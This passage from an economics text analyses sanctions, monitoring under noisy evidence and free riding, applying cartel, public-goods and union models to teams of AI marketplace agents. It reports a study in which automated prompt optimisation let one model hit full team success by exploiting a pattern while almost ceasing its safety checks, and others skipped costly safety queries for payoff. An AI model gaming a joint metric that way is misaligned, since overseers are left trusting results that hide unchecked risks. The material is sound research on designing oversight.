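The amount of fraud that gets past the four marketplace agents depends on how active the fraudsters are as well as on the agents' work, so even the joint result is uncertain evidence of compliance. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, analyse this problem for a cartel whose members see the market price but not each other's output. A low price may mean that a member secretly produced more than its share or that demand was weak. The members agree on a trigger price, and when the market price falls below it, they all compete for a fixed time before resuming the cartel. A member that overproduces gains now but makes this breakdown more likely, and the scheme works if the expected loss from the breakdown offsets the gain.

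The four marketplace agents could use the same scheme. In the linear game, each earns 32 when all contribute and 20 when none does, and an agent that keeps its tokens while the others contribute earns 44. Suppose each round lasts a week, and a bad week, in which a lot of fraud gets through, has probability 0.1 if all four contribute and 0.4 if one does not. After a bad week, all four stop contributing for a fixed time. If each agent values next week's income at 99 percent of this week's, Green and Porter's condition implies that this breakdown must last at least six weeks to deter shirking. Even though nobody then shirks, a bad week still comes after ten weeks of cooperation on average, so the agents spend 6 weeks out of every 16 in a breakdown, and average income falls from 32 to 27.5.

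Longer breakdowns cannot make up for very weak evidence. In this example, if shirking raised the chance of a bad week only from 0.1 to 0.15, no breakdown, however long, would deter it. A breakdown punishes agents by taking away future cooperation, and false alarms would already have made that cooperation worth too little for its loss to deter shirking.

Green and Porter point out that the firms in their model know a low price reflects weak demand, because in equilibrium nobody defects. The firms still respond by going back to competing. If they ignored low prices, each would have a reason to overproduce, and once the others are competing, competing is each firm's best choice too.

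Their model requires an industry that is stable over time and a signal that reflects conduct imperfectly. Firms can choose only how much to produce, so they cannot single out a suspect for punishment. Each firm's only private information is its own output, so the model excludes hidden types. If costs were hidden, a bad week might mean that one agent's cost had risen so far that cooperating was no longer worthwhile for it, and a breakdown would not change that. If the group included an agent of an opposed type, that agent would want a breakdown and could cause another each time cooperation resumed.

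When agents can see each other's actions and only their types are hidden, they can often avoid breakdowns in cooperation. *Collusion and Price Rigidity* (Athey, Bagwell and Sanchirico, 2002) studies a cartel in which prices are public but each firm privately learns a new cost in every period. The cartel would like the firm with the lowest cost to make the sale, but this tempts firms with higher costs to charge less and pretend their costs are low. Discouraging them takes lower prices or price wars. Among schemes that punish all firms equally, sufficiently patient firms can do as well as possible without price wars. Under a further condition on the distribution of costs, the best such scheme has every firm charge the same price whatever its cost.

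For the marketplace agents, this would mean giving each agent the same quota of examinations. Low-cost agents would do no more than the others, which is wasteful, but no agent would gain by misreporting its cost. Athey and colleagues note that a cartel can do better by treating firms differently over time, so that a firm with high sales today gives up some sales later. Agents could likewise take turns, but both quotas and turn-taking depend on seeing who did the work.

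### Experiments with noisy observation

Ambrus and Greiner (2012), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, tested how people behave when the evidence is slightly unreliable. They had 339 students play 50 rounds in groups of three. In each round, a member either kept 20 tokens or contributed all of them, which gave every member 10. Contributing thus cost the member 10 tokens and gave the other two 10 each. In half of the treatments, each contribution had a 10% chance of being publicly recorded as no contribution, while non-contributions were always recorded correctly. Some groups could not punish. In others, members could pay to reduce another member's income, by 3 tokens for each token spent under regular punishment and by 6 under strong punishment.

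| Punishment | Contribution, accurate records | Earnings, accurate records | Contribution, 10% errors | Earnings, 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.59 | 22.80 | 4.04 | 22.02 |
| Regular | 12.40 | 23.66 | 9.60 | 19.10 |
| Strong | 17.61 | 25.45 | 16.04 | 23.48 |

With accurate records, harsher punishment raised both contributions and earnings. When records contained errors, it still raised contributions, but groups with regular punishment earned less than groups with none (19.10 tokens a round, compared with 22.02), and groups with strong punishment earned about as much as groups with none. The loss under regular punishment is significant in Ambrus and Greiner's regressions but not in a simpler comparison of group averages. Errors more than doubled the use of regular punishment. This punishment cost the average member nearly 6 tokens a round, including tokens spent punishing others,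 while the additional contributions brought in less than 3.

Their averages also give a rough estimate of the net expected sanction. Under regular punishment with errors, a non-contributor lost about 6.7 tokens a round and a contributor about 1.8, a difference of 4.9. With accurate records the difference was only 3.4, yet members contributed more, so a smaller net sanction doesn't explain why errors did so much harm. Ambrus and Greiner point to how members reacted to punishment. Contributors who were punished were less likely to contribute in the next round, and errors caused contributors to be punished more often.

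*Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni, 2010) varied the error rate instead of the severity. Groups of four played ten periods of the linear game with a return of 0.4 per token. Each player saw another's true contribution with probability 1, 0.9 or 0.5, and otherwise saw a random number. Each token spent on punishment took 3 tokens from the punished player.

Players punished more when the evidence was poor, contrary to the experimenters' expectations. They used 12.8 percent of their opportunities to punish when signals were accurate, 17.5 percent at 0.9 accuracy and 25.2 percent at 0.5, although each punishment became slightly milder. At 0.5 accuracy, players contributed an average of 11.3 tokens with punishment and 8.8 without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. With punishment, they realised only 10 percent of the possible gains from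 cooperation, compared with 44 percent without it.

Even a 10 percent error rate lowered the gains that groups realised in the last five periods, from 69 percent of the possible total under accurate signals to 44 percent, though contributions hardly changed (16.8 tokens compared with 16.4). Grechenig and colleagues conclude that high standards of proof are probably best when information is poor, even if they rule out sanctions altogether. A designer could build such a standard into AI agents and so avoid the human tendency to punish more when the evidence is worse, but the records would still contain errors.

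Changing who decides on punishment may also help. In Ambrus and Greiner (2015), *Democratic Punishment in Public Good Games with Perfect and Imperfect Observability*, punishment by majority vote led to more cooperation and higher earnings than individual punishment, even with unreliable records, mainly because fewer cooperators were punished. Giving one person the power to punish ended the punishment of cooperators but did not increase cooperation in Fischer et al. (2016), *Monopolizing sanctioning power under noise eliminates perverse punishment*. When players could choose between institutions in Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni (2016), *Information-sensitive Leviathans*, the popularity of a central authority depended on how well they could observe contributions and on whether cooperators were safe from punishment.

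### AI agents with hidden effort

Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, applies the economics of hidden effort to AI agents in a purely theoretical model. A designer sees one noisy measure of a team's total output and pays each agent a fixed amount plus a bonus b per unit of measured output. The agents dislike variation in their pay. Ray justifies this by noting that a very low payoff might exhaust an agent's budget and cause it to power down. The noise grows with the number of agents n, according to a function G(n). If v is the price of a unit of output, r the agents' aversion to risk, k a measure of how costly effort is, and σ² the underlying uncertainty of the measurement, the best bonus is

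b = v / (1 + r k G(n) σ²)

Noisier measurement therefore lowers the best bonus, and agents work less than they would if the designer could see their effort. But the designer can also choose the size of the team. Suppose G(n) = n² and the best team has ten agents, so b is half of v. If σ² then quadruples, the best bonus for a team of ten falls to a fifth of v. If the designer instead cuts the team to its new best size of five, b stays at half of v. Ray proves that when the designer adjusts team size this way, changes in σ² don't affect the best bonus if G is a power function.

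The designer could also pay a supervising agent to reduce the noise. The supervisor's effort is also hidden, so its pay must depend on the team's measured output, which gives it a reason to make the measurement more precise. Ray's agents never want to leave, because the designer raises their fixed pay until it covers the risk. If a group punishes members by mistake and does not compensate them, they may want to leave. The worker agents are also identical, with known costs, so the designer does not have to consider how a bonus would affect agents with different objectives.

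Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, provides evidence on that question. In this text game, each agent has a case with several options, one of them secretly unsafe, and only another agent can find out which. That agent must pay a query cost and give up a local reward of 0.35, and it can then post an anonymous warning. In the two-agent test that isolates incentives, a scripted partner ensures that a query leads to team success, worth 1 in total, of which the tested agent receives a share α. Querying pays when

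α > 0.35 + query cost

With a query cost of 0.10, an agent that receives less than 45 percent of the benefit does better by not querying, although the team loses 0.55.

Malenfant recorded 3,015 decisions per model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed the predicted boundary closely. It never queried when querying would have lowered its payoff by 0.05 and always queried when doing so would have raised its payoff by 0.05. Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra behaved almost identically. But Anthropic's Fable 5 queried in 97.9 percent of the decisions where querying lowered its payoff, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 46.3 percent, although both identified the better-paid choice correctly every time. In their written reasons, they sometimes acknowledged the loss and gave priority to keeping the other agent from an unsafe choice.

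The game has no sanctions, but a net expected sanction for not querying would enter the same inequality. If an agent receives 30 percent of the benefit and a query costs 0.10, a net sanction of 0.15 would close the gap. Sol would probably respond to it, while Fable would hardly need it. But Fable's behaviour in this test does not predict its behaviour elsewhere. In the full game, without scripted partners, its query rate fell from 55.6 to 5.6 percent as the query cost rose from 0 to 0.15.

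Malenfant also found a weakness in judging a team by its joint result. Automated prompt optimisation raised the team success of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 from 22.2 to 100 percent, while its query rate fell from 51.1 to 0.3 percent. In the standard version of the game, the unsafe option always had the highest visible value, and the optimised prompt exploited this pattern. A group penalty triggered by failure would never have applied, although the agents had almost stopped checking. When Malenfant changed the pattern but kept the prompt, team success fell to 12.5 percent and then to zero.

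## Diminishing returns to stronger sanctions

If a sanction brings in too few agents, the obvious response is to increase it. The return is the gain in participation, or in the project's chance of success, for each unit added to the net expected sanction. Returns diminish when each added unit yields a smaller gain than the one before.

### Returns in the ten-agent example

In the ten-agent project, at least seven agents must join, success is worth 1 to each agent, and private costs range evenly from 0 to 1. The cutoff equals the chance of being pivotal plus the net expected sanction, so one can pick a share of agents joining and work back to the sanction it requires. For 60 percent, the chance of being pivotal is 84 × 0.6⁶ × 0.4³ = 0.251, and the sanction must supply the remaining 0.349. The same calculation for other shares gives:

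| Net expected sanction | Share joining | Chance of success | Percentage points of success gained per 0.01 of added sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | |
| 0.326 | 40% | 5% | 0.2 |
| 0.336 | 50% | 17% | 11 |
| 0.349 | 60% | 38% | 16 |
| 0.433 | 70% | 65% | 3.2 |
| 0.624 | 80% | 88% | 1.2 |
| 0.855 | 90% | 99% | 0.5 |

Small sanctions achieve almost nothing in this example. A group that tried 0.1, 0.2 and then 0.3 would succeed at most 2 percent of the time and might give up just before the steep part of the curve. Increasing the sanction from 0.326 to 0.349 raises the chance of success from 5 to 38 percent. Returns diminish only above about 0.35, and the last step in the table takes an increase ten times as large to gain 11 percentage points.

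Raising the value of success to each agent from 1 to 1.2 turns the steep rise in participation into a jump. Any net expected sanction between 0.295 and 0.312 then allows several equilibria. At 0.31, about 39 percent of agents join if they expect 39 percent to join, and about 63 percent join if they expect 63 percent. Once the sanction passes 0.312, the low equilibrium disappears, so participation jumps from 42 to 63 percent and the chance of success rises from 7 to 47 percent. If agents expect others to behave as they did last time, the group can then lower the sanction to just above 0.295 and keep part of this gain. About 57 percent of agents still join, and the project succeeds about 31 percent of the time.

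### Why returns fall

A stronger sanction raises the cutoff and gets agents with costs just above the old one to cooperate, so it achieves less when few agents have costs in that range. The table doesn't show this effect because it assumes costs are evenly spread, so every rise of 0.1 in the cutoff adds another 10 percent of agents. Real costs may well cluster. If they followed a bell curve around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.15, raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.6 would add 25 percent of agents, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 would add only 2 percent.

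The participation curve in the table bends because an agent's chance of being pivotal changes with participation. Raising participation from 50 to 60 percent requires the cutoff to rise by 0.1. The chance of being pivotal rises from 0.164 to 0.251, which supplies most of that increase, so the sanction has to grow by only 0.013. The chance peaks when two thirds of the agents join, then falls because the others will probably reach the threshold anyway. As participation goes from 80 to 90 percent, it falls from 0.176 to 0.045. The sanction must then grow by 0.231 to supply the whole 0.1 rise in the cutoff and replace the 0.131 of lost motivation.

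In general, a very small increase in the net expected sanction raises the cutoff by

1 / (1 − bπ′)

times as much, where b is the benefit of success and π′ is the rate at which the chance of being pivotal rises with the cutoff. When half the agents join, π′ is 0.984, so with b = 1 the multiplier is 64. When 80 percent join, π′ is −1.32 and the multiplier is 0.43. With b = 1.2, bπ′ exceeds 1 at 50 percent participation, which is where the jump comes from. In the linear game nobody is ever pivotal, so neither the steep rise nor this particular decline occurs.

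The chance of success can also level off while participation is still rising. Raising participation from 60 to 70 percent adds 27 percentage points to the chance of success, but raising it from 90 to 100 percent adds only 1, because nine out of ten agents are usually more than enough to reach a threshold of seven.

Stronger sanctions can stop increasing cooperation much earlier if some agents are opposed types, meaning that no available sanction can make them join. If each agent has a 30 percent chance of being opposed, at most 70 percent of agents join on average, and the chance of success cannot exceed 65 percent. A net expected sanction of 0.73 is already enough to make all the others join. A heavier sanction only increases the losses of the agents that stay out, and the group would do better to look for a project with a lower threshold.

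### When a fine displaces willing cooperation

All of this assumes that a sanction leaves an agent's other motives unchanged. A field experiment suggests that this may be wrong for people. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied late pick-ups at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, where a teacher had to stay behind with any child collected late. After four weeks of observation, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child for delays of ten minutes or more. A babysitter at the time earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The centres removed the fine after twelve weeks, and the observers kept counting late pick-ups for another four.

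| Average late arrivals per centre per week | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled under the fine and did not fall when the fine ended. One interpretation is that the fine led parents to see lateness as a service they could buy rather than a breach of duty. In terms of the cutoff rule, a parent who felt obliged to be on time had a low private cost of complying, and the fine raised that cost by more than the amount of the fine.

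Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that doesn't require a change in parents' sense of duty. The contract with parents didn't mention lateness, so at first they could not know what would happen if they were late too often. The centre might even have expelled their child. The fine gave them reason to believe that nothing worse would follow, and that reason remained after the fine ended. This explanation would also fit AI agents that draw inferences from the rules they face. If a marketplace introduces a small fee for skipping examinations, an agent that had feared a ban may conclude that the fee is the worst it can expect.

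In contrast to Haifa, late pick-ups fell in Asnières-sur-Seine, a French town that began charging late parents at its 32 children's centres in January 2013. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, report that the monthly average fell from about 159 in 2012 to 96 in 2013. They attribute the difference to three features of the scheme: the town consulted parents before adopting the charge; it justified the charge by the trouble that lateness caused staff, not on financial grounds; and the charge rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, with exclusion of the child as a last resort. The figures compare two years in a single town, so something else may have contributed to the fall, and they don't show how much each feature mattered. But the threat of exclusion fits the second explanation of the Haifa result, since parents in Asnières had no reason to think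 that a fine was the worst that could happen.

Even if the Haifa effect is general, it is strongest for small sanctions. Gneezy and Rustichini expect that a very large fine would have stopped the lateness. Displacement therefore does more to worsen the poor returns to small sanctions than to explain the diminishing returns to large ones. It is unclear whether displacement occurs in language models. In Malenfant's game, Fable 5 usually checked for its partner at a loss to itself, but the game had no sanctions, so we don't know whether a small fine would have made it check less.

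### What stronger sanctions cost the group

The sanction that maximises participation may not be the best one for the group. In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), Becker asks how many offences a society should permit. If deterrence were the only aim, the state could make conviction almost certain and set every punishment above the offender's gain. Becker instead minimises the sum of the net harm from offences, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the cost of punishing them. A fine causes society almost no net loss, because someone else receives what the offender pays. Imprisonment harms the prisoner and also requires others to pay for guards and buildings.

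The same distinction matters in the ten-agent example. The next table shows the average payoff an agent can expect before it learns its own cost, first if the group shares the fines equally, then if the sanctions are bans that benefit nobody. In the last column, the bans are based on imperfect evidence, so an agent that stayed out has a 90 percent chance of being banned and one that took part has a 10 percent chance.

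| Net expected sanction | Share joining | Shared fines | Bans | Bans with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.349 | 60% | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 0.433 | 70% | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| 0.624 | 80% | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| 0.855 | 90% | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

With shared fines, the payoff peaks at 0.59, when the net expected sanction is about 0.78 and 86 or 87 percent of agents join. A stronger sanction makes agents join even though their cost of effort exceeds the benefit to the group. At 90 percent participation, one more participant raises the ten agents' combined expected benefit by 10 × 0.045 = 0.45, but the agents still outside all have costs above 0.9.

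Bans move the peak up to about 0.94, even though they are the wasteful kind of sanction, because a group that gets nearly everyone to join has hardly anyone left to ban. Mistaken bans lower the peak to about 0.83, because heavier sanctions then also hurt the agents that took part.

With poorer evidence, the best sanction may be none. If a ban has a 70 percent chance of hitting an agent that stayed out and a 30 percent chance of hitting one that took part, the average payoff is negative whatever the size of the ban. Without any sanction, nobody joins and everyone gets 0. Very light bans reduce payoffs only slightly but achieve nothing, and bans heavy enough to make success likely leave the average at about −0.02 or lower. These figures exclude the resources spent on monitoring, which would lower the payoff under every sanction.

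### Experiments that varied the strength of punishment

Nikiforakis and Normann (2005), in *A Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Good Experiments*, tested stronger punishment directly. They had 120 people play ten periods of the same four-player linear game as in the marketplace example, in fixed groups. After seeing the others' contributions, a player could buy punishment points at 1 token each. Each point took 1, 2, 3 or 4 tokens from its recipient, depending on the treatment. A fifth treatment had no punishment. Players got new random labels every period, so nobody could build a reputation or take revenge on a known punisher.

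| Tokens lost per point | Average contribution | Average contribution, periods 6–10 | Average earnings per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 4.69 | 1.87 | 22.81 |
| 1 | 8.05 | 6.51 | 22.33 |
| 2 | 11.83 | 11.38 | 23.90 |
| 3 | 15.87 | 17.38 | 26.15 |
| 4 | 17.03 | 17.93 | 28.09 |

Average contributions flatten only at the last step up in sanction strength. The first three steps add 3.4, 3.8 and 4.0 tokens, and the fourth adds 1.2, or only 0.6 in the second half of the experiment. This is weak evidence about the shape of the curve. Each treatment had six groups, and Nikiforakis and Normann do not report the difference between the two strongest treatments as significant. Players also could not contribute more than 20 tokens, so an average above 17 had little room to rise.

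Groups with the weakest punishment earned slightly less than groups with none, because the punishment cost more than the extra contributions brought in. Although contributions had almost stopped rising by the last step, earnings still rose by 1.9 tokens because players punished less. Over the ten periods, punishment took 606 tokens from players in the groups where a point cost its target 3 tokens, and 408 where it cost 4. A stronger threat can therefore keep benefiting a group after it has mostly stopped raising contributions, provided that the group's members seldom have to carry it out.

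The treatments don't correspond exactly to the net expected sanction, because the experimenters varied the price of hurting someone and the players chose how much to punish. Still, the results resemble Ambrus and Greiner's results with accurate records, where doubling the strength of punishment raised contributions somewhat less than introducing it had.

A much larger experiment casts doubt on how much the strength of sanctions matters. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) varied 14 features of the game at once, across 360 experimental conditions and 7,100 participants, and ran each version with and without punishment. In the first wave, punishment raised average contributions from 73 to 80 percent of the endowment but lowered efficiency from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 means that nobody contributes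 and 1 that everybody contributes everything. A second wave gave similar results, though the loss of efficiency was smaller and fell just short of statistical significance. Across settings, the effect of punishment on efficiency ranged from a 43 percent gain to a 44 percent loss.

Alsobay and colleagues then trained statistical models to predict efficiency under punishment in games outside the training data. The impact of a punishment relative to its cost was the least useful feature for prediction, and communication was the most useful. Scrambling the information on whether players could chat raised the prediction error by 60 percent, more than three times as much as scrambling any other feature. Longer games made punishment more effective only when players could communicate.

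This is consistent with Nikiforakis and Normann, who varied only the strength of punishment. A feature can matter within one setting and still predict little across hundreds of settings that differ in more important ways. Contributions without punishment were also far higher in the newer experiment, so stronger punishment had less room to raise them. Alsobay and colleagues also acknowledge that their model may have fitted quirks in the data on punishment strength. Still, the result suggests that designers may achieve more by letting agents talk than by making penalties harsher.

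The human curve may not apply to language models at all. The 2026 paper *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* describes simulations in which the option to punish slightly lowered contributions.

### Certainty and severity

A group can raise the expected sanction by catching more offenders or by punishing each one harder. An agent that defects with a 20 percent chance of losing 10 tokens expects to lose 2. Doubling either the chance or the penalty raises the expected loss to 4. Becker shows that the agent's attitude to risk determines which change deters it more. An agent that dislikes risk is deterred more by a 20 percent chance of losing 20 tokens than by a 40 percent chance of losing 10. The reverse is true of an agent that enjoys risk, and an agent that cares only about the average loss is deterred equally by both.

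Raising the chance of detection also costs more than raising the penalty. Catching offenders takes police and courts, or in a marketplace, computing time and audits, while a larger fine costs little more to collect than a small one. Becker concludes that if offenders are neutral or averse to risk, the cheapest policy is to make detection extremely rare and the penalty very large. He observes that English-speaking countries tended to combine severe punishments with a low chance of capture in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. But judges commonly believe that a higher chance of punishment deters more than a harsher punishment, and estimates for seven major felonies in the United States pointed the same way. In Becker's theory, this means that offenders, on balance, like risk.

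Laboratory results are mixed. Anderson and Stafford (2003), in *Punishment in a Regulatory Setting*, added a fine for free riding to a public goods game and found that the fine's severity had a larger effect than its probability. Friesen (2012), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, also found that raising severity deterred more than an equivalent rise in probability. Baumann and Friehe's experiment with uncertain evidence suggested the opposite. Such experiments use small stakes, and their subjects may have different attitudes to risk from people who commit felonies, so these results don't settle the question for other populations.

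Mistaken sanctions weaken the case for severity. In Becker's basic model, only actual offenders are punished. Suppose instead that a sanction of size 1 hits half of the agents that stay out and a tenth of those that take part. The net expected sanction for staying out is then 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Doubling the sanction raises this to 0.8, but it also raises a participant's expected loss from 0.1 to 0.2. Better monitoring that catches 90 percent of the agents that stay out, without sanctioning more participants, achieves the same 0.8 and leaves a participant's expected loss at 0.1. Monitoring has this advantage only if it becomes more accurate, because catching more offenders by accepting weaker evidence also means sanctioning more participants by mistake.

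Severity also has an upper limit when an owner can abandon a penalised agent and start again under a new name. Suppose a marketplace can take at most 0.9 from an owner and never punishes a participant by mistake. If it catches half of the agents that stay out, the net expected sanction is 0.45, about 71 percent of agents join, and the project succeeds 68 percent of the time. If it catches 90 percent, 88 percent of agents join and the project succeeds 98 percent of the time. Because its penalties are capped, the marketplace can't use Becker's cheap policy of rare and enormous penalties. Better detection is also hard to sustain if inspectors can choose whether to check, a problem that the inspection game describes.

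Agents that learn by trial and error are another reason to prefer more certain sanctions to more severe ones. If staying out brings a sanction 1 percent of the time, an agent has a 37 percent chance of staying out a hundred times without being sanctioned. Until it is sanctioned, its experience gives it no reason to change, however large the penalty. An agent that can read the rules and work out its expected loss can account for the penalty before experiencing it. If it simply maximises its average score, it should respond equally to certainty and severity.

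## The union model of pressure on non-members

In the examples so far, the group or an authority sets a sanction that stays the same however many agents join. In a trade union, part of the sanction on non-members is the disapproval of fellow workers, which grows as more of them join. Economists have modelled this pressure among workers whose sensitivity to it varies and is private.

### Why unions have free riders

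A union negotiates wages for a whole workplace or industry, and employers pay the negotiated wage to both members and non-members. In the United States, a 1935 law entitles every worker covered by a union contract to the same pay, benefits and grievance procedures. Only members choose to pay for the bargaining, through their dues. In a large workplace, one worker's dues hardly affect the wage, so a worker who cares only about money is better off not joining.

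In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that a large group can overcome this problem in only two ways. It can compel people to join, or it can offer members a private benefit, such as insurance, that outsiders cannot get, and fund the public good as a by-product. Olson thought that most unions relied on "compulsory membership and coercive picket lines".

Booth (1985), in *The free rider problem and a social custom model of trade union membership*, finds a gap in both answers. Compulsion costs money, and Olson's theory leaves open who pays for it. A union that funds its bargaining by selling insurance can lose customers to an insurer that charges less because it does no bargaining. This kind of funding works only if the union is the sole supplier of what it sells, as a professional association may be for a certificate of skill. Booth also cites a 1980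 British survey in which closed shops, workplaces that require union membership, affected only a quarter of employees. Even in areas with high membership, 19 percent of workers were not in closed shops. Compulsion may therefore explain much of British membership at the time, but not all of it.

The free-rider problem is open to dispute. Booth and Bryan, in *The Union Membership Wage-Premium Puzzle*, cite American and British studies in which members earned substantially more than non-members covered by the same kind of union agreement. If membership caused that difference, it would be a private benefit of the kind Olson described. But workers who join may differ from those who don't in ways that affect their pay.

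### Loss of standing as a sanction

Booth's own explanation builds on George Akerlof's 1980 theory of social customs, in which people follow a custom even when it puts them at a disadvantage, because breaking it would damage their reputation in the community. Booth assumes a custom of joining the union. Members then gain a reputation for not being a "scab" (a worker who lets the others down), and no competing insurer can sell them that reputation. It is worth nothing when the union has no members and becomes more valuable as membership grows.

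Booth assumes that all workers are identical. Suppose that union dues are 16 a month and that every worker would pay 50 a month to escape the disapproval of an entire workforce. If disapproval comes only from union members and is proportional to their share of the workforce, a worker would pay 16 a month to escape it when membership is 32 percent. Everyone therefore joins if membership is above 32 percent, and everyone leaves if it is below. Booth proves that the only stable outcomes in such a model are a union of everybody and no union at all.

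Naylor (1989), in *A Social Custom Model of Collective Action*, shows that this all-or-nothing result comes from the assumption of identical workers. If workers differ enough, union membership can settle somewhere between none and all of them. Each worker has a private sensitivity, which measures how much the worker values reputation among fellow workers. Members gain reputation in the model, but Naylor points out that an equal loss for non-members would lead to the same decisions.

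### A worked example

Let a worker's sensitivity be the amount that the worker would lose each month by being the only non-member. If a share m of the workforce has joined, staying out costs the worker sensitivity × m. The worker joins if this is at least as large as the dues d, which means that

sensitivity ≥ d/m

Now suppose that sensitivities are spread evenly from 0 to a highest value e. The share of workers who want to join is then 1 − d/(em). Membership is in equilibrium when this share equals m:

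m = 1 − d/(em), or m² − m + d/e = 0

With dues of 16 and sensitivities from 0 to 100, d/e is 0.16 and the equation has two solutions, 80 percent membership and 20 percent membership. At 80 percent, workers join if their sensitivity is at least 16/0.8 = 20, and 80 percent of workers meet that condition. At 20 percent, the threshold rises to 16/0.2 = 80, and 20 percent of workers meet it.

Only the higher level is stable. If membership starts at 25 percent, 36 percent of workers want to be members. Once they have joined, 56 percent do, then 71 percent, and membership approaches 80 percent. If it starts at 19 percent, only 16 percent want to be members, and after that nobody does. Twenty percent is therefore a tipping point between growth and collapse. A union with no members is also always an equilibrium, because non-members then face no disapproval.

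The next table keeps dues at 16 and varies how strongly workers feel the pressure:

| Highest sensitivity | d/e | Stable membership | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.27 | no union | none |
| 64 | 0.25 | 50% | 50% |
| 76 | 0.21 | 70% | 30% |
| 100 | 0.16 | 80% | 20% |
| 200 | 0.08 | 91% | 9% |
| 400 | 0.04 | 96% | 4% |

Doubling the highest sensitivity from 100 to 200 adds 11 percentage points to membership, and doubling it again adds only 5. The workers who remain outside are those who care least about their standing, and someone who doesn't care at all will never join, however strongly the others disapprove. Naylor shows that full membership can be stable if everyone cares enough about their standing. In this example, that requires the least sensitive worker to lose at least 16 by being the only one outside.

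Stronger pressure also makes the union harder to destroy. With sensitivities up to 100, it can lose three quarters of its members before it reaches the tipping point, and with sensitivities up to 400, it can lose more than nine tenths. Near the top of the table, by contrast, a small change can destroy the union. With sensitivities up to 100, raising the dues from 24 to 26 cuts stable membership from 60 percent to zero. Lowering the dues to 16 afterwards doesn't restore it unless more than 20 percent of workers rejoin at about the same time.

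These calculations leave out the wage gain because workers receive it whether or not they join, and Naylor assumes that no single worker affects its size. No worker is pivotal in the sense of the cutoff rule, so the net expected sanction has to cover the whole cost of joining. Pressure can therefore sustain a union that achieves very little. At 80 percent membership, members pay 16 and non-members lose an average of 8 through disapproval, for an average loss of 14.4 per worker. A union that raised wages by 10 would leave workers worse off on average, but its membership would be just as stable.

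### How a union gets started

A union with no members stays empty however strong the disapproval is, since sensitivity × 0 is 0. Naylor describes several ways a union can still form. A group larger than the tipping point can agree to join at the same time. Some workers may also join out of duty, whatever the others do. If these workers make up slightly more than 20 percent of the workforce in the main example, enough others follow to bring membership to at least 80 percent.

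A union can also begin as a friendly society, a club that provides insurance to its members. Many workers might join because the insurance is worth more than the dues. If the society later drops the insurance and turns to wage bargaining, it starts bargaining with full membership. Its leaders can foresee the free-rider problem, so they have a reason to teach loyalty before it arises. If they succeed, membership falls only to the stable level. Olson's private benefit can therefore help start the union even if it doesn't help maintain it. Naylor admits that the model doesn't explain why workers would accept the lesson in loyalty.

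Naylor also considers guilt, a loss g that a worker suffers from staying out regardless of what others do. A worker then joins if sensitivity is at least (d − g)/m. A fixed fine on non-members would also be subtracted from d. With dues of 16, a fine of 8 has the same effect as halving the dues, so membership settles at 91 percent and the tipping point falls to 9 percent. But nobody joins an empty union until the fine reaches 16, because every worker pays the same dues. In the earlier ten-agent example, a sanction smaller than the highest cost was enough to start the project because some agents had very low costs.

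With a fine of 16 or more, everybody joins. If the custom of joining has taken hold by the time the authority removes the fine, membership falls only to 80 percent. Formal sanctions might therefore start an arrangement that informal pressure can maintain. In the Haifa day-care experiment, however, parents did not return to their old punctuality when the fine ended. A fine for staying out of the union could likewise lead workers to see staying out as something they can pay for, which would lower the sensitivities on which the union later depends.

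Starting a union is harder still if non-members respect each other for staying out. In Naylor's version of this case, a worker joins if sensitivity × (2m − 1) is at least d, so no union can survive with half the workforce or less. With d/e at 0.16, no union can survive at any membership level. With d/e at 0.08, membership is stable at 90 percent, close to the earlier 91 percent, but the tipping point rises from 9 percent to 60 percent.

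### Evidence from right-to-work laws

American law provides a test of what happens when a union loses the power to compel payment. A union contract can require every private-sector worker it covers, including non-members, to pay dues or an equivalent fee, except in states that ban such requirements. States have been free to pass these bans, known as right-to-work laws, since 1947. Covered workers in these states get the negotiated wage whether or not they pay. A Supreme Court ruling in 2018 gave public employees in every state the same right not to pay.

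Fortin, Lemieux and Lloyd (2022), in *Right-to-Work Laws, Unionization, and Wage Setting*, studied five states where right-to-work laws took effect between 2011 and 2017: Indiana, Michigan, Wisconsin, West Virginia and Kentucky. They used survey data from 2007 to 2019 to compare workers there with workers in states that had never adopted such a law. Before the laws, the share of workers covered by union contracts followed similar trends in both groups of states. Relative to the other states, coverage in the adopting states then fell by 1.7 percentage points in the year of adoption and 4.0 points after five years.

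Public employees account for most of this fall. Averaged over the years after adoption, coverage fell by 6.2 points in the public sector and 0.8 points in the private sector. The public-sector figure comes mainly from Wisconsin, where a 2011 law also limited collective bargaining and required public-sector unions to win a vote every year to stay certified. Without Wisconsin's public employees, the estimated effects are much smaller and often not statistically significant. Fortin and colleagues therefore regard their main estimates as an upper limit on the effect of the right-to-work provisions alone. They also advise caution because only five states changed their laws. When they allow for correlated errors within each state, the estimates become less precise.

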